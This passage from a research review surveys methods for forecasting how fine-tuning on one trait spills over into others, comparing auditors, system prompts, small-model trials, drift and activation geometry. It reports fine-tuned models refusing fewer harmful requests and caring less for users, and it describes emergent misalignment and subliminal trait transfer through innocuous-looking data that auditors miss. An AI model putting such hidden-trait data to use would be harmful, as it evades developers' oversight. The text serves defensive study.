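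| The model's prediction of its own spillover | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the opposite direction, from *B* to *A* | 0.18 |

The best forecast came from running the same fine-tune on another model, and Ye and colleagues give further evidence that this works. They developed their datasets by testing them on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets also produced the intended behavior in all five of the other models they tried, which had up to 14 billion. The share was 84% for datasets whose effects all three language-model auditors had predicted, but 53% for those whose effects none of them had predicted. Trials on a small model are therefore less reliable for datasets whose effects auditors fail to predict, which are the ones where a developer most needs such trials.

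In AlignmentForecastBench, too, results from weaker models helped every frontier model that received them. Most of the gain came from the first result, so a developer may not need many small models. But finding no harm in a small model is weaker evidence than finding harm. Ye and colleagues included only datasets that affected the small model, so they can't say how often a dataset that leaves it unharmed will harm a larger one.

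A developer can use a system prompt to forecast the effects of fine-tuning without training the model. To predict what fine-tuning on narcissistic answers will do, for example, the developer can tell the model to be narcissistic and test its other traits. This requires knowing which trait the data shows. Putting example answers from the dataset in the prompt avoids that requirement. This method predicted fine-tuning well in the base model, with a correlation of 0.67, but poorly in the chat model, with a correlation of 0.16. The chat model was also harder to influence with examples, which failed to bring out the trait in six of 24 attempts.

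Claude made its forecasts from the test questions and scoring rubrics without seeing any results. Hunter and colleagues gave it different theories to work from. One was that fine-tuning selects a persona. Another was that traits are directions in activation space and spillover depends on the angles between them. Claude had no access to activations, so it had to guess these angles. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory did clearly better than telling Claude to use its intuition.

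For the forecast from human psychology, Claude matched the traits to established personality measures and assumed that the traits would be related to each other in models as they are in people. This worked best for pairs that are strongly related in people, where the correlation was 0.41. The forecast failed most clearly for cooperation. Training models toward cooperation made them less agreeable and less caring toward users, the opposite of what human data would suggest.

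Models were poor at predicting their own spillover. They got the direction right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude. They might improve with training, but training can also change the behavior they are predicting. This happened in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), where models fine-tuned to predict their own behavior became much better at it. On one test, part of the apparent gain came from the models becoming more typical, which made them easier to predict without self-knowledge.

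### Drift in behavior and in activations

Drift did as well as a system prompt, although it ignores the trait being trained. To predict the effect of training toward *A* on *B*, Hunter and colleagues averaged the effects on *B* of training the same model toward every other trait:

forecast of *S*(*A* → *B*) = average of *S*(*A*′ → *B*) over the other traits *A*′.

The forecast for a given *B* is therefore almost the same whichever trait the developer trains. It resembles the past frequency *α* in AlignmentForecastBench, which also scores well overall without distinguishing between datasets. The correlations in the table pool all pairs of traits, so some of the other forecasts, including the one from other models, may succeed partly because they predict drift.

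In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning generally made the model claim sentience more often, refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for users. These changes look like a partial return to the model's state before it was trained as an assistant. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the chat model.

Fine-tuning on data that showed no particular trait moved Qwen3.5-9B in the same direction on those three traits, but less far. The source of the training answers matters too. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary answers written by three other models. With answers from Qwen3-8B, the changes in Llama's traits had a correlation of 0.90 with the initial differences between the two models. The correlation was 0.71 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.38, no better than chance, with Nemotron. A developer who knows which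 model wrote the data can test that model's traits to get some idea of how fine-tuning will change the trained model.

Hunter and colleagues also looked for the pattern of spillover in activations, using the 24 fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B-Base from an earlier version of the project. For each fine-tune, they ran 50 neutral prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and took the average difference between the two models' activations at layer 31. This average difference is the fine-tune direction, which describes how training changed the model's activations.

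The shared drift axis accounted for 52% of each direction's length on average. All 276 pairs of directions had positive cosine similarities, from 0.09 to 0.84, so no two fine-tunes moved the model in opposite directions, even when they had opposite effects on behavior.

A shared axis makes positive similarities likely whatever the traits are. If 52% of a direction's length lies along the axis, the similarity between two directions is

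cos = 0.52² + (1 − 0.52²) × cos(remainders) = 0.27 + 0.73 × cos(remainders),

where the remainders are what is left after removing the axis. Two fine-tunes whose remainders have nothing in common would still have a similarity of 0.27. For the total to be negative, the similarity of the remainders would have to be below −0.37. But the shared axis isn't the whole explanation, because traits that should be opposites, such as caring about people and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than random pairs even without it.

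Hunter and colleagues then compared the directions with groups of traits that tended to change together in behavior. A factor analysis of the earlier data had found six such groups. Only one of them, empathy, also appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain. Grouping the directions by similarity gave five clusters that only partly matched the six behavioral groups. The results were similar at two other layers.

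This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict spillover from the geometry of activations, but the evidence is limited. The analysis used one model, one layer at a time, and neutral prompts, which may not bring out the relevant differences. It also took the directions from finished fine-tunes, so it didn't test a forecast made before training. Hunter and colleagues didn't check whether persona vectors from the original model would have predicted the spillover.

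### How drift can make a direction look accurate

The shared axis can also make a useless signal look good. Suppose every fine-tune makes a model more compliant and less caring, and shifts its activations toward the compliance direction and away from the care direction. The table gives invented results for three fine-tunes.

| Fine-tune | Shift toward compliance | Change in compliance | Shift toward care | Change in care |
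|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.5 | −3.1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.7 | −2.9 | −1.1 |

The Pearson correlation across all six pairs of shifts and changes is 0.99, but the signal ranks the fine-tunes in reverse order on both traits. For example, fine-tune 1 has the largest shift toward compliance but the smallest increase in compliant behavior. The high correlation shows only that the directions give the correct sign of the drift.

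Researchers can avoid this error by subtracting each trait's average across fine-tunes from both the shifts and the changes in behavior, then correlating what remains. In this example, the correlation would be −1. Comparing the models with others fine-tuned on harmless data using the same training recipe also removes most of the drift.

### Direct comparisons

AlignmentForecastBench and the spillover study could both be used to test whether internal signals give better forecasts than other methods, but neither has included forecasts from an activation method. Ye and colleagues offer their datasets for testing such methods and cite several, but they report forecasts only from people and language models.

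Li and colleagues leave a similar gap. Besides distance between activations, they suggest measuring closeness to the training data by gradient similarity or by perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is under the model, but they tested neither. Perplexity needs only the model's output probabilities, so it would be a natural measure to compare with activation distance.

A few studies have compared internal and external forecasts of fine-tuning on a smaller scale. In *Where do LLM values come from*, neither text embeddings nor activations were consistently better. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared Manipulating Data Features, which adds a dataset's average activation to the original model, with a keyword search and with GPT-4o reading the data. Both text methods scored zero, but the researchers had already used keyword and language-model filters to remove any visible sign of the bias. The result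 shows that text methods fail on data filtered in this way, but it is little evidence of how they would perform on ordinary data.

The most thorough comparison of forecasting methods is for a related problem, activation steering. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues steered three models toward about 50 behaviors each, measured the effects on 67 behaviors, and tested how well several methods could rank the side effects of a new steering direction.

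Comparing written descriptions of the behaviors hardly worked, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.10. The cosine similarity between steering directions did somewhat better, at 0.14 to 0.28. Their own method reached 0.35 to 0.39 by estimating what happens to a steering direction as it passes through the model. It uses a matrix *W*, fitted to activations from ordinary text, which predicts activations a few layers later. The forecast for the effect of steering toward *i* on behavior *j* is

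*r*ⱼ · *Wv*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is the steering direction and *r*ⱼ is a probe that detects behavior *j* at the later layer. For example, let *v*ᵢ be (1, 0) and *r*ⱼ be (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, which suggests that steering will suppress the behavior. If the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (1, 2), the forecast becomes −1 + 2 = 1, and steering should increase it.

This method can also handle cases where trait *A* affects trait *B* differently than *B* affects *A*, which cosine similarity can't. Steering Gemma 3 4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it must be wrong about one of these effects. Fine-tuning probably has the same problem, since spillover from *A* to *B* poorly predicted spillover from *B* to *A* in supervised training. The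 maximum accuracy of a forecast based on angles between persona vectors would therefore be low.

Predictions based on past results still did best. Copying the measured side effects of the most similar behavior gave correlations of 0.47 to 0.52. The average effect on each behavior also predicted which side effects would be largest better than the researchers' method did, much as drift and base rates do well for fine-tuning. One shared pattern, from terse answers to elaborate ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

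The winning method was partly internal, though, because Ong and colleagues used the similarity between steering directions to choose which past result to copy. For fine-tuning, a developer could similarly use activations to find the earlier dataset most like the new one and predict a similar outcome. This would combine the two kinds of forecast, and AlignmentForecastBench has the past outcomes needed to test this approach on its open-weight models.

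### Which forecasts a developer can use

A company that fine-tunes a proprietary model through its developer's service usually can't see activations or gradients. It can still test system prompts, run a trial on a smaller model, and have a language model read the training data. Internal signals are therefore mainly an option for model developers and people who work with open weights.

Base rates and drift require data from past runs. An organization that fine-tunes often can collect this data by giving all its finished models the same tests. Chen and colleagues fitted their scaffold to 2,336 cases from 154 fine-tunes, though the gains leveled off after about 1,000 cases. An organization with no past runs should probably spend its money on a trial on one small model instead. Past runs also need to resemble the new one. Both studies used small datasets, and the scaffold's results all come from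 supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, where there may be no finished answers to read, the best forecast in the spillover study came from the same training on other models (0.63), and a system prompt reached 0.52.

The compute needed to check every row matters more as datasets grow. The scaffold's auditor normally samples 100 to 200 rows. If 1% of rows are harmful, a random sample of 150 has a 22% chance of containing none, though the auditor can also search the text for suspicious words. Projections can cover every row with little compute. Kowal and colleagues note that they are orders of magnitude faster than gradient methods, which seem more robust. A developer could use projections to choose which rows a language model reads. This would be especially helpful if the harmful rows are rare but easy to recognize.

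The loss during training is another signal that doesn't require looking at activations. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that misalignment mostly rose as the loss on the harmful training data fell. If a small trial shows this relationship for a particular dataset, the developer can use it to estimate how misaligned the model will become in a longer run. The loss also falls on good data, so the developer can't tell from the loss whether the data is good or harmful.

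Internal methods have the fewest good alternatives when the training data looks harmless, because the most convenient ones don't work. If the data is lists of numbers generated by a teacher model that prefers cats, a language model reading the lists will find no sign of that preference, and the developer won't know which trait to request in a system prompt. A trial on a different small model is likely to miss the effect, because subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. The developer can fine-tune a copy of the actual model and test it, but has to think of the right tests. With access to the weights, the developer can also search for a prompt that would explain the data, as Hu and colleagues did, or look for a trace of the trait in the gradients.
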